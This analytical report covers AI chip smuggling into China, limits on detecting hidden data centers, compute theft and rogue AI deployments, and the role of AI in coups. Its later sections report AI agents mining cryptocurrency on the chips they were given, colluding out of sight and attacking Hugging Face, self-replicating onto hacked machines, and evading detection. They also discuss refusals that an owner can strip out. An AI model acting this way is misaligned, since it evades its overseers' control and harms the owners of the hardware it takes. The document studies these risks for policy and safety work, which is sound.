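Epoch AI estimates the Chinese end of the trade by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters for the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times found 70 to 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers for that year, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. For example, 75 dealers selling 1,600 chips each, near the middle of both ranges, would sell 120,000 chips in total. Epoch AI also assumes that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through dealers, which raises the total to about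 146,000. Its simulation gives a somewhat higher figure because it includes a few very large dealers. One dealer reportedly sold almost $400 million worth of chips in about three months of 2025. Over both years, this method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents.

Combining the two, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about a third of China's computing power and 3 percent of the world's, roughly what the American company xAI had at the time. At the upper end, most of China's computing power would be smuggled.

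Earlier estimates were lower. The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS 2023) expected that people could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year if they tried, and thought the number should ideally stay in the tens or hundreds. CNAS (2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that figure to the end of 2025 and got 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's total is higher mostly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips were Nvidia's fast Blackwell models.

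These estimates agree fairly well, but this only weakly confirms them, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of its method for counting dealers from CNAS.

### Customs records, seizures and a rack in Shanghai

Trade records are a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Two countries' records of the same trade rarely match exactly, and not every server contains AI chips, so some of the gap may not be smuggled AI chips. But the gap covers only trade with Malaysia, and 180,000 H100-equivalents is already more than a quarter of Epoch AI's middle estimate.

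Searches of public documents find far less. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China over three years. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months, for $1.7 million. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem, because it counted only chips named in the documents.

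Customs officers do not catch much either. In October 2026, Malaysian officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport seized 30 servers, worth about $12 million, that were declared as electrical components, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports that officials link the network behind the shipment to at least five cases, worth over $25 million in all. That total is less than 1 percent of the gap in the trade records, though the two figures cover different periods.

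Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* explains that the $2.5 billion in the Supermicro case is the value of the front company's purchases. Prosecutors specifically describe only about $510 million worth of servers going to China, all within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. They also say the accused showed inspectors replicas of the servers. In October 2026, the Justice Department announced the arrest of another dealer over servers worth more than $300 million. According to Diario TI, neither case is known to have produced a conviction.

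Legally exported chips can still be smuggled into China. In November 2026, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips turned up in a Shanghai data center. *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (The Rakyat Post, 2026) reports that the rack's Taiwanese maker, Gigabyte, traced the serial numbers and found that it had legally shipped the rack to a customer in Malaysia as a sample in late 2025. Gigabyte had the export permits and a signed promise not to resell to restricted destinations. Malaysia's trade minister has since urged Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers, so the government evidently does not have a full list.

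Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled, with our chips in it," according to BusinessToday's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*. He said the problem lay with the customers of Nvidia's customers' customers, and denied that Nvidia had knowingly broken any rules.

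The testimony about Megaspeed is more useful for judging whether a seller can police its buyers. Nvidia's general counsel put Megaspeed on a no-sale list in June 2025, after some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments were blocked. Nvidia has still found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled anything, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), and both Nvidia and the Justice Department are still investigating. Nvidia has every serial number on file and has had a year and a half to look, but it has not established where tens of thousands of its chips are. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Nvidia probably had the controls of a video game chip company (KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026)).

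### What the controls still achieved

The controls have not failed. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that since 2022, about 72 percent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, counting the chips China makes itself. China cannot easily make up the difference at home. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

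Epoch AI's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories by the end of 2025. Smuggled chips bring the country's total to about 1.9 million, compared with about 1.7 million for OpenAI alone.

Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which give them access to more computing power. The New York Times' *How a blacklisted Chinese tech giant kept buying America’s best AI chips* reports that Aivres, the American subsidiary of a Chinese company that the United States blacklisted in 2023, exported at least $5.6 billion worth of technology to Southeast Asia in less than two years. Much of it went to data centers and technology firms that serve companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance.

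The controls also made chips more expensive and scattered them. Smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. One dealer told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Many small orders do not form a cluster that can train a leading model, even if the total number of chips matches xAI's.

Small orders are enough to run a model, though. A server with eight Nvidia B300 chips sold for around $1 million on China's gray market in April 2026, according to TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia*. Six of these chips can hold Kimi K3. The article also describes a Chinese company that offered 80 of these servers to Russian customers, although nobody has confirmed that it delivered any. For a buyer who needs one server, export controls mostly raise the price. If the rough estimate for 16 H100s scales up, the 660,000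 smuggled H100-equivalents could match 200,000 to 4 million workers, even on tasks with long inputs.

### How small a site can be and still be found

Under a treaty that covers every large cluster, such as the one Scher and colleagues drafted, inspectors also have to find chips that an owner has not declared, including chips that nobody smuggled. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how the outward signs of a data center fade as it gets smaller.

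Cooling equipment is the most distinctive sign of a hidden data center. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and needs an array of cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant, yet its computers fit into 2,000 square meters. Few buildings of that size have such equipment. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A site with a tenth as many chips can use the same kind of air-cooled machines as a hospital or a supermarket.

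| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling | What else looks like it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide, plus cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or a concrete pad | Up to 30,000 data centers, plus large hospitals, hotels and cold stores |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of businesses in the United States alone |

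The smallest site in the table fits inside a 12-meter shipping container. The rack in Shanghai, at roughly 180 H100-equivalents, was not much bigger.

In 2025, Joshua Clymer built a program that recognizes data centers in satellite images. In a test, it found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four sites is a very small sample, but one would expect these misses given the sites' cooling equipment.

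Paper records can trace more chips than satellites can. Of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but the same chips could instead fill 10,000 sites with 100 chips each. Even when the owner is known, the location often isn't. Epoch AI has located the sites of only about 15 percent of the chips, though it looked only for large sites.

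### The enforcement breaking point

Koopmanschap and Barten call the amount of computing power at which a policy stops working the "enforcement breaking point". For inspections meant to find secret sites, they put it at around 10,000 H100-equivalents if owners don't try to conceal the sites. If owners do, inspectors cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

They find no such point for a treaty's other two tasks, monitoring declared chips and keeping new chips inside the system. Inspectors handle those chips one by one, so lowering the limit adds work but does not make it impossible.

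Proposed treaties would require inspectors to detect much smaller sites. Besides the limit of 16 H100s, Koopmanschap and Barten list a plan by Miotti and colleagues that would require licenses from 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 100 H100s, and one by Aguirre that starts at 10¹⁸, about 1,000. Data centers at all three limits are too small for satellites to identify.

Two trends make the problem worse. Better methods cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year, and chips do about 1.6 times as much computation per watt each year. If both trends continue, a project that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents and 100 megawatts in 2026 will need about 3,700 H100-equivalents and 0.9 megawatts in 2029. Its power use would fall from that of one of the larger industrial sites in its region to that of a big hotel.

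Koopmanschap and Barten admit that the figure of 10,000 rests on a single study that used public images. Intelligence agencies may well see more. They also say that nobody has studied deliberate hiding thoroughly, and they leave out gaming chips, political obstacles and what governments would do once they found something. Clymer's test had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real boundary could lie anywhere in that range.

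### Counting chips from the factory onward

Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart think inspectors should mainly track chips rather than look for buildings. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, they calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. They think a state could probably hide a site that size. Twenty such sites could share a large training run, and a government could afford this even if it cost 30 percent more than using one site.

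Buildings are also a poor target for inspections because most data centers have nothing to do with AI, which used less than 20 percent of their power when Scher and Thiergart wrote. Inspecting the others would turn up very few AI chips, and it would cause a lot of friction because some of them run governments' secret networks. Inspectors could instead follow each chip from the factory, as under the draft treaty, since fewer than 20 factories are necessary for making AI chips.

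Baker and colleagues propose much the same in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Koopmanschap and Barten list the plan's measures as production tracking, a registry of locations, whistleblower protection, interviews and short-notice inspections. They agree that tracking would help a great deal. If it accounted for every new chip, inspectors would have to search only for chips that existed when the agreement began.

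The smuggling cases suggest how well inspections under a treaty might work. Counting exposed the gap at Megaspeed, and serial numbers led from Shanghai back to Malaysia. But the count came after the chips had gone, and the replicas in the Supermicro case suggest that inspectors need to test the machines as well as count them. A treaty would give inspectors legal rights that Nvidia's staff lacked, and both China and the United States would have promised to help.

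Tracking cannot recover chips that are already missing, and those chips will stay useful for years. To find them, inspectors would need help from people who know where they are.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) ranks whistleblowers first among ways to find secret projects. The American securities regulator already pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests similar rewards, and asylum that extends to a whistleblower's family. International search warrants would be another tool. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which cannot refuse, but no member has ever used this power.

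Whistleblowers are most useful against large projects. A site with tens of thousands of chips needs builders, electricians and technicians, any of whom might report it. A few people can look after a container of chips, and if copies of a model do the work inside, there may be nobody else to report it. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of about eight H100s. Researchers developed around half of the new methods in two well-known models on smaller clusters than that.

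### Data centers under the sea

Some people worry that a state could hide a data center on the seabed. Microsoft ran a capsule with 864 servers off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander operates underwater data centers commercially. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether an underwater data center could hold 100,000 H100-equivalents for a large training run.

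Power and cooling are manageable. The site would need 150 to 200 megawatts, which existing undersea cables can carry, and seawater would cool the machines cheaply. Repairs are the main difficulty. When Meta trained a large model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Technicians often fix such faults by unplugging a part or cleaning a fiber, which they cannot do inside a sealed capsule. The owner would have to install many spare parts and connections in advance and accept long delays.

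An underwater data center would be hard to detect once it was running. Satellites probably wouldn't detect its heat except in shallow, calm water. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of its transformers from 5 to 20 kilometers away, but ships and wind farms make similar sounds. Its construction would be much easier to detect. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which takes the same skills as building the data center's capsules, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would find it easier to hide a data center underground or in an ordinary industrial building.

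Hardware failures, the main obstacle to undersea data centers, matter less for running copies than for training. One fault can stop thousands of chips during training, but when a server running finished models breaks, only the copies on that server stop. In Microsoft's undersea capsule, fewer than 1 percent of the servers failed in two years, about an eighth of the rate on land. But somebody who wants to run a few thousand copies has little reason to put the chips underwater when they fit in a container on land.

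### Training sites and sites that run copies

This table shows the sizes at which a site becomes visible and what a site of each size could do. The training column assumes the chips work at 40 percent of their peak speed for six months. The last two columns scale up the rough estimate for 16 H100s running Kimi K2.6.

| H100-equivalents | Largest training run in six months | Workers matched, short inputs | Workers matched, long inputs |
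|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.3 million to 25 million | 30,000 to 600,000 |
| 10,000 | 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 130,000 to 2.5 million | 3,000 to 60,000 |
| 1,000 | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 13,000 to 250,000 | 300 to 6,000 |
| 100 | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | 1,300 to 25,000 | 30 to 600 |

Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could do that in five months, and satellites would very probably find it unless the owner went to great lengths to hide it. A site with 1,000 would need 40 years, but it could train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in about three months. Hidden sites are therefore also a problem for training limits as low as the draft treaty's.

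A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents is large for running copies of an AI. Those copies could do the work of at least a few hundred people, and the site's cooling equipment would look like a supermarket's. If the smuggled chips in China were split into groups of 100 H100-equivalents, they would fill 6,600 sites, each able to run copies on its own. Training a model like Grok 4 in five months would require bringing about a seventh of those chips together in one place or linking a thousand of the sites over the internet.

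## Models running on stolen computing power

Unlike smugglers, people who steal computing power use chips that belong to someone else, who bought them legally and doesn't know about the extra use. Location checks and registries do little against this theft, because the chips are where they should be. A permit that runs out would not stop it either, since the thief would use up the owner's allowance.

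Criminals now regularly use other people's chips and model accounts. AI agents have occasionally misused chips that their developers gave them, but there seems to be no confirmed public case of a model that keeps itself running on stolen chips with nobody in charge.

### Criminals with other people's accounts

Security researchers use the term LLMjacking for running a language model at someone else's expense. Often the thief steals a key, the code that a company's software uses to send requests to a model. The model keeps running in the same data center, and the victim gets the bill.

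Google and its security firm Mandiant investigated several such thefts in 2026, at companies in finance, retail, technology and transport. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that some victims were charged more than $100,000 in a single day, and some bills reached $1 million. In one case, a thief made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, costing nearly $1 million. If a day of office work takes $7 to $30 worth of tokens, as estimated for Claude Opus 4.7, that amount would pay for roughly 33,000 to 140,000 days of work. The thief was supplying Jet Night, a service that sells unlimited access to AI models for about $60 a month, so many customers probably shared the stolen access.

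In March, somebody also stole one of METR's keys and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks (METR, 2026), or about $29,000 a day, enough for the work of roughly 950 to 4,100 people. METR did not notice sooner because its own tests use huge numbers of tokens, and because the developer had given it the credits for free, so it had no bill to check.

Sellers of stolen AI access offer discounts of up to 97 percent, and some promise a new account if the old one stops working, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report. But the shortage of computing power apparently affects criminals too, since the average price of stolen AI accounts has more than doubled in 2026, according to Google research reported by the Japanese outlet ITmedia (2026).

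A stolen key works only until the victim or the company that runs the model cancels it. Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because victims discovered the thefts. Thieves can avoid this by using victims' chips directly. Criminals and state-linked groups, including a Chinese espionage group according to LB.ua, have installed their own models on victims' servers. ITmedia describes an intruder who ran several large machines with AI chips on a victim's cloud account.

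Some owners let anyone on the internet run models on their machines. *Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS and Censys, found about 175,000 such machines in 130 countries over 293 days. Most were online only intermittently, but 23,000 of the machines accounted for the majority of the activity. About 5,000 were both capable and reliable, and these were online 87 percent of the time.

Attackers are looking for such machines. The security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an open model, and it received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. In the summer of 2026, somebody sent it the full instructions for an attack agent, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*. The agent was meant to use hijacked models to plan break-ins, steal data and install software that mines cryptocurrency,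 for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person. The decoy did not carry out the instructions, as Infosecurity Magazine (2026) notes, so the capture shows what the operators wanted but not how many victims they had. Sysdig (2026), another security company, saw somebody run a similar tool on an open model in June. That one was still being tested, according to IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*

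### Agents that misused the chips they were given

Sometimes the misuse starts with the AI system itself. Researchers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba were training an agent called ROME when the company's cloud firewall reported a burst of security violations from their training servers. The researchers first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker, but the violations kept returning at times when the agent was running code. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that the agent had diverted some of the training chips to mine cryptocurrency, although this was not part of any task it was given.

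The researchers don't say how many chips or how much money was involved, so the theft may have been tiny. They explain it as a side effect of training by trial and error, and nothing they describe suggests that the agent had a use for the proceeds. Still, mining turns computing power into money, which can rent more computing power. The researchers learned of the theft from the firewall, not from the progress of the training run.

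A much larger incident took place at OpenAI in July 2026. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attackers were a small fraction of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had started in that round of tests.

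Earlier in the year, METR studied whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. It had access to the companies' best internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that agents in that period could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them very hard to shut down. METR expected that to change substantially within months, and models have improved a great deal since.

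### Copies without an owner

A model outside anyone's control would have to find new machines by itself. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to copy a model onto deliberately vulnerable machines. The most successful agent did so in 81 percent of the attempts it did not refuse.

Critics were not very alarmed. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence said in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that the agents had carried out fairly standard steps of a break-in. He also said that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos needs too much hardware to spread this way. Other experts pointed out that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored network would look suspicious. Watkins worries more about criminals who use agents to speed up ordinary attacks.

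The criminal cases support Watkins on that last point. The argument about size is sound for the largest models, but it weakens as small models improve. It also doesn't apply to an agent already inside a developer's data center, where both the hardware and the weights are available.

### What stolen machines can run

A model running on stolen machines has to fit in their memory. Kimi K3 needs 20 linked H100s, and few servers that strangers can reach have even one such chip. Air and colleagues think that finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable chips is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. The open machines that SentinelLABS counted mostly run small models, most commonly with 8 to 14 billion weights. These are usually compressed to four bits per weight, at which size a 14-billion-weight model takes up about 7 gigabytes.

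In principle, a thief could divide a large model among many small machines. The RTX 5090 gaming chip has 32 gigabytes of memory, so about 50 of them could barely hold Kimi K3's weights. But internet connections are 100 to 1,000 times slower than those inside a data center, according to *Decentralized Training Looms* by Pluralis, a company that promotes training across scattered machines. Every token would have to pass through all 50 machines in turn. If each handover took 50 milliseconds, one token would take 2.5 seconds, and a thousand tokens would take 42 minutes. A copy in a data center writes that much in about half a minute, even at the slow speed of 35 tokens per second. The 50 machines could work on many copies' text at once, so total output would fall less than the speed of each copy, but each copy would still be far slower than a person.

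The machines also have to be on at the same time. Suppose each is online 87 percent of the time, like the most reliable machines in the SentinelLABS count, and they fail independently. All 50 would be online together only 0.87⁵⁰ of the time, or about 0.1 percent. Spare machines would help but would use up more of the stolen hardware. So a thief with scattered machines would do better to run a small, less capable model on each one.

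Training a leading model on stolen machines is even less likely. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that decentralized training is growing about 20-fold a year and is technically possible at the largest scale, but that the people doing it are unlikely to gather enough chips to reach that scale this decade. Thieves would also lose machines whenever owners noticed.

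Owners notice large thefts more easily than small ones. Crystal Morin of Sysdig told IT Brew that a thief who uses 2 billion tokens a day may cause a visible spike, while lighter use might go unnoticed. By the Opus 4.7 estimate, 2 billion tokens is the work of about 70 to 290 people.

How many machines a thief can hold depends on how soon owners act. In the simplest case,

N = r × t

where N is the number of machines the thief holds at any time, r is the number newly taken each day, and t is the number of days before an owner shuts the thief out. Air and colleagues cite a Mandiant figure of 10 days for the median time companies take to detect an intrusion. Somebody who takes 10 machines a day would then hold about 100. If owners noticed within a day, the thief would hold only 10.

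If the copies take over new machines themselves, the rate of capture, r, grows with the number of copies, N. The number of copies rises only if each one captures, on average, more than one new machine before its owner shuts it down, just as an infection spreads only if each patient infects more than one other person. Faster detection can therefore stop the spread even if many machines remain vulnerable. Growth also stops when the copies run out of machines with enough memory.

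### How much could be taken

The largest well-documented pool of other people's computers was Folding@home, which lets volunteers donate their computers' spare time to medical research. In March 2020, early in the pandemic, it briefly reached about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second on more than 2 million devices. That equals about 18,000 H100s doing the same full-precision arithmetic. It equals only 1,200 H100s at their usual peak speed, but that speed is about 15 times higher because it is measured at lower precision, so the first comparison is fairer.

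The world will have about 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, by the rough estimate made earlier. The table compares several pools of computing power with that total. Its figures for stolen home machines are generous, because they are based on every machine having an RTX 5090, which calculates about a fifth as fast as an H100.

| Pool of computing power | H100-equivalents | Share of the world's stock |
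|---|---|---|
| The 5,000 best open machines | 1,000 | 0.002 percent |
| Folding@home at its peak | 1,200 to 18,000 | 0.002 to 0.03 percent |
| $1 million worth of stolen model use every day | 25,000 | 0.05 percent |
| All 175,000 open machines at once | 35,000 | 0.07 percent |
| 600,000 home computers | 120,000 | 0.2 percent |

The third row is calculated as if thieves repeated the nearly $1 million theft every day and all the money paid for Blackwell chips at $4.08 an hour. The true number would be lower because part of the price of tokens is profit. In the last row, each of Folding@home's roughly 600,000 devices that were not ordinary processors is counted as a modern gaming chip.

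A share below 0.1 percent therefore seems plausible today, and reaching 0.2 percent would take an unprecedented theft. This is a guess, and the true share could be higher, because the SentinelLABS count covers only one popular program for running models and nobody knows how many thefts go unnoticed. On the other hand, Folding@home's volunteers wanted to take part, whereas a thief's victims would try to get their machines back.

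Theft of computing power inside a large AI company could quickly change the estimate. One percent of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 was 17,000 H100-equivalents, about as many as Folding@home had at its peak. Those chips have fast connections and plenty of memory, so none of the difficulties of using scattered machines would apply.

### Whether a small share is enough

Hardly anyone in this debate expects stolen chips to rival those of the large developers. People who think defenders can contain rogue models argue that legitimate users would have far more computing power. If rogue models held 0.05 percent of the total, everyone else would have about 2,000 times as much. A bigger operation would also be easier to find, and governments could track new chips more carefully, which would leave rogue models with older hardware.

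Others reply that keeping such models small is much easier than getting rid of them. Dozens of separate groups of copies could survive even if investigators found most of them. SentinelLABS could not identify the type of network behind nearly a fifth of the machines it found, and no central authority could switch them all off. Theft may not be necessary either, since one participant in the debate had recently rented 24 H100s, enough to hold Kimi K3, without an identity check.

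These positions are compatible, since a rogue operation could be small and still very hard to eliminate. How much such an operation matters depends on how many copies a particular harm requires.

Some harms require a large share of computing power. A rogue group trying to overtake OpenAI in AI research would have 25,000 H100-equivalents against OpenAI's 1.7 million, even if it carried out a million-dollar theft every day. A coup would also require a great many copies of the model.

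Breaking into a hospital's computers takes far fewer copies. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and a single rack of 72 chips can run about 1,000 copies of Kimi K2.6 on short inputs. That rack has 0.0003 percent of the world's computing power. Designing a pathogen might take only a few copies, though somebody would still have to do the laboratory work.

Spam and fraud need many copies of a model but not a very good model, so small models on scattered home machines may be enough. For a difficult break-in, a thief needs a much better model. The best models are available only through accounts, which their developers can monitor and close. The hardest theft to guard against may therefore be when a thief runs a strong open-weight model on one good server with linked chips, and the server's owner rarely checks its load.

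## What scarce people did that scarce chips do not

To attack Hugging Face with 700 human hackers instead of AI agents, someone would have had to recruit them, and some would probably have refused, quit halfway or gone to the police. Projects that needed skilled people were limited by those people's judgment as well as by their number. A cap on chips can at best replace the limit on numbers, because chips run harmful work as readily as ordinary work.

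### The argument about coups

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar build *AI-Enabled Coups* on this difference. Their argument comes down to three premises:

1. Anyone who wanted to seize power, or keep it, has needed many people to cooperate.
2. AI systems will be able to do those people's work.
3. Whoever commands the computing power commands that work.

If all three are true, nobody is left who could refuse.

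History gives good reason to think that people's cooperation matters. In August 1991, hard-line coup leaders in Moscow wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within days. But a single refusal often achieves nothing. In 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The army went in under other commanders and court-martialed him.

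A coup is difficult because so many people have to go along with it. Suppose it needs 100 people in key positions, and each has a 95 percent chance of cooperating. If they decide independently, the chance that all 100 cooperate is only 0.6 percent. If 100 copies of one model do those jobs instead, they will probably all cooperate or all refuse, so the chance that all 100 cooperate is about 95 percent. Real people don't decide independently, since soldiers tend to join whichever side seems to be winning, so the true difference is smaller, though probably still large.

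Whether AI can do the work depends on the job. No model can occupy a television station, and the models of late 2026 still fall short of a good office employee. AI is closer to being able to do surveillance. A secret police force used to need thousands of officers to read letters and listen to calls. Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* quotes Dario Amodei's speculation that a system able to break into any computer could read the world's electronic communications and list everybody who disagrees with the government. In a leaked memo, Amodei also told Anthropic's staff that the Pentagon could legally buy data on citizens' movements and have AI build profiles of them. He wrote that near the end of contract talks, the Pentagon offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted one phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data".

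### Whether a model could refuse

A model that replaces a soldier or an analyst might still refuse to help with a coup if its developer trained it to, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to do. This would work better than human conscience in one respect, because every copy would refuse and a plotter could not find a more willing one, as the Chinese army did among its generals.

But whoever controls a model's training can also remove its refusals from every copy at once. Developers sometimes have ordinary reasons to do so. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, OpenAI was using a pre-release model with reduced refusals in the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. The tests measured hacking ability, which would have been hard to measure in a model that refused to hack. Anyone who downloads an open-weight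 model can also retrain it to refuse less.

A model also has to recognize what it is helping with. A plotter could have one copy draft a decree, another list judges' home addresses, and a third plan truck routes. Human staff with such narrow jobs might share what they know with each other. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) describes employees of the big AI companies doing so in group chats, encrypted messages and private dinners. Copies of a model are less likely to get the chance, because operators have had good reason since the Hugging Face attack to keep them from communicating freely.

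A plotter who replaces people with AI also loses the people who could monitor the AI, which might then take power for itself. That risk could deter a careful plotter, but it hardly protects anyone else.

Trained refusals are therefore a useful check on customers, who can't change the model. The main worry here is the owner, who can change it, so refusals are a weak check unless someone independent can verify which version is running.

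### What employees can still stop

AI companies have handed more of their own work to AI than almost anyone else, so they are a good place to look for what remains of the human check.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter to the US government. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, later put the number of signers at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8 to 10 percent of the staff at such companies. That implies a total staff of roughly 14,000 to 17,000.

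The signers wanted the government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, but they did not demand an immediate slowdown or threaten to stop working. Gold reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) that Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed the letter and that both companies responded warmly. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he signed because having a plan seemed better than panicking in a crisis.

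A single resignation had a more visible effect. In September, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and publicly accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Within about a week, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. OpenAI also committed that month to placing outside safety auditors inside the company. Coxon's resignation was not the only cause, since Altman had already suggested in July that companies might have to pace development.

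Then, around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that Korbak says the only reason OpenAI gave him was how he had communicated with METR, which was his job, and that Balesni denies leaking the company's intellectual property. OpenAI says all three violated its policies on sensitive information. Its full statement, in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), mentions a further, unspecified breach of trust and denies that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns.

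Outsiders can't tell who is right, but an employee who is thinking of talking to an auditor now has to consider that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute partly about doing so.

Employees have also had little success in stopping military contracts. Google dropped Project Maven after its staff protested, but Palantir took over the contract, as Lovely points out. In early 2026, nearly 1,000 Google employees and more than 100 at OpenAI signed a letter opposing the use of their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. Both companies later agreed to make their AI available to the Pentagon for "any lawful use". Google DeepMind's British employees voted in May to unionize, partly because of Google's deal.

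### What the 90 percent means

Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). The figure comes from the company's filing to sell shares to the public. The average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024.

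The 90 percent figure does not show that Anthropic could now do without its engineers. Mint's *90% of code at Anthropic now written by AI* reports that Amodei gave the same figure in October 2025 and said the company would need just as many engineers, or more. Its staff grew from 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026. Anthropic also does not define a "contribution", or say how much of Claude's code goes into use without human changes. If both figures measured the same thing, the remaining 10 percent would come to about 4.5 times as much code per engineer as in 2024, so either people are contributing more than before or the figures are inconsistent.

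Another comparison in the filing looks more threatening to staff. The value of Claude's work inside Anthropic has exceeded the company's payroll since April, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. But Anthropic values that work at the prices it charges customers, and its payroll figure leaves out pay in shares, which can be a large part of a researcher's income.

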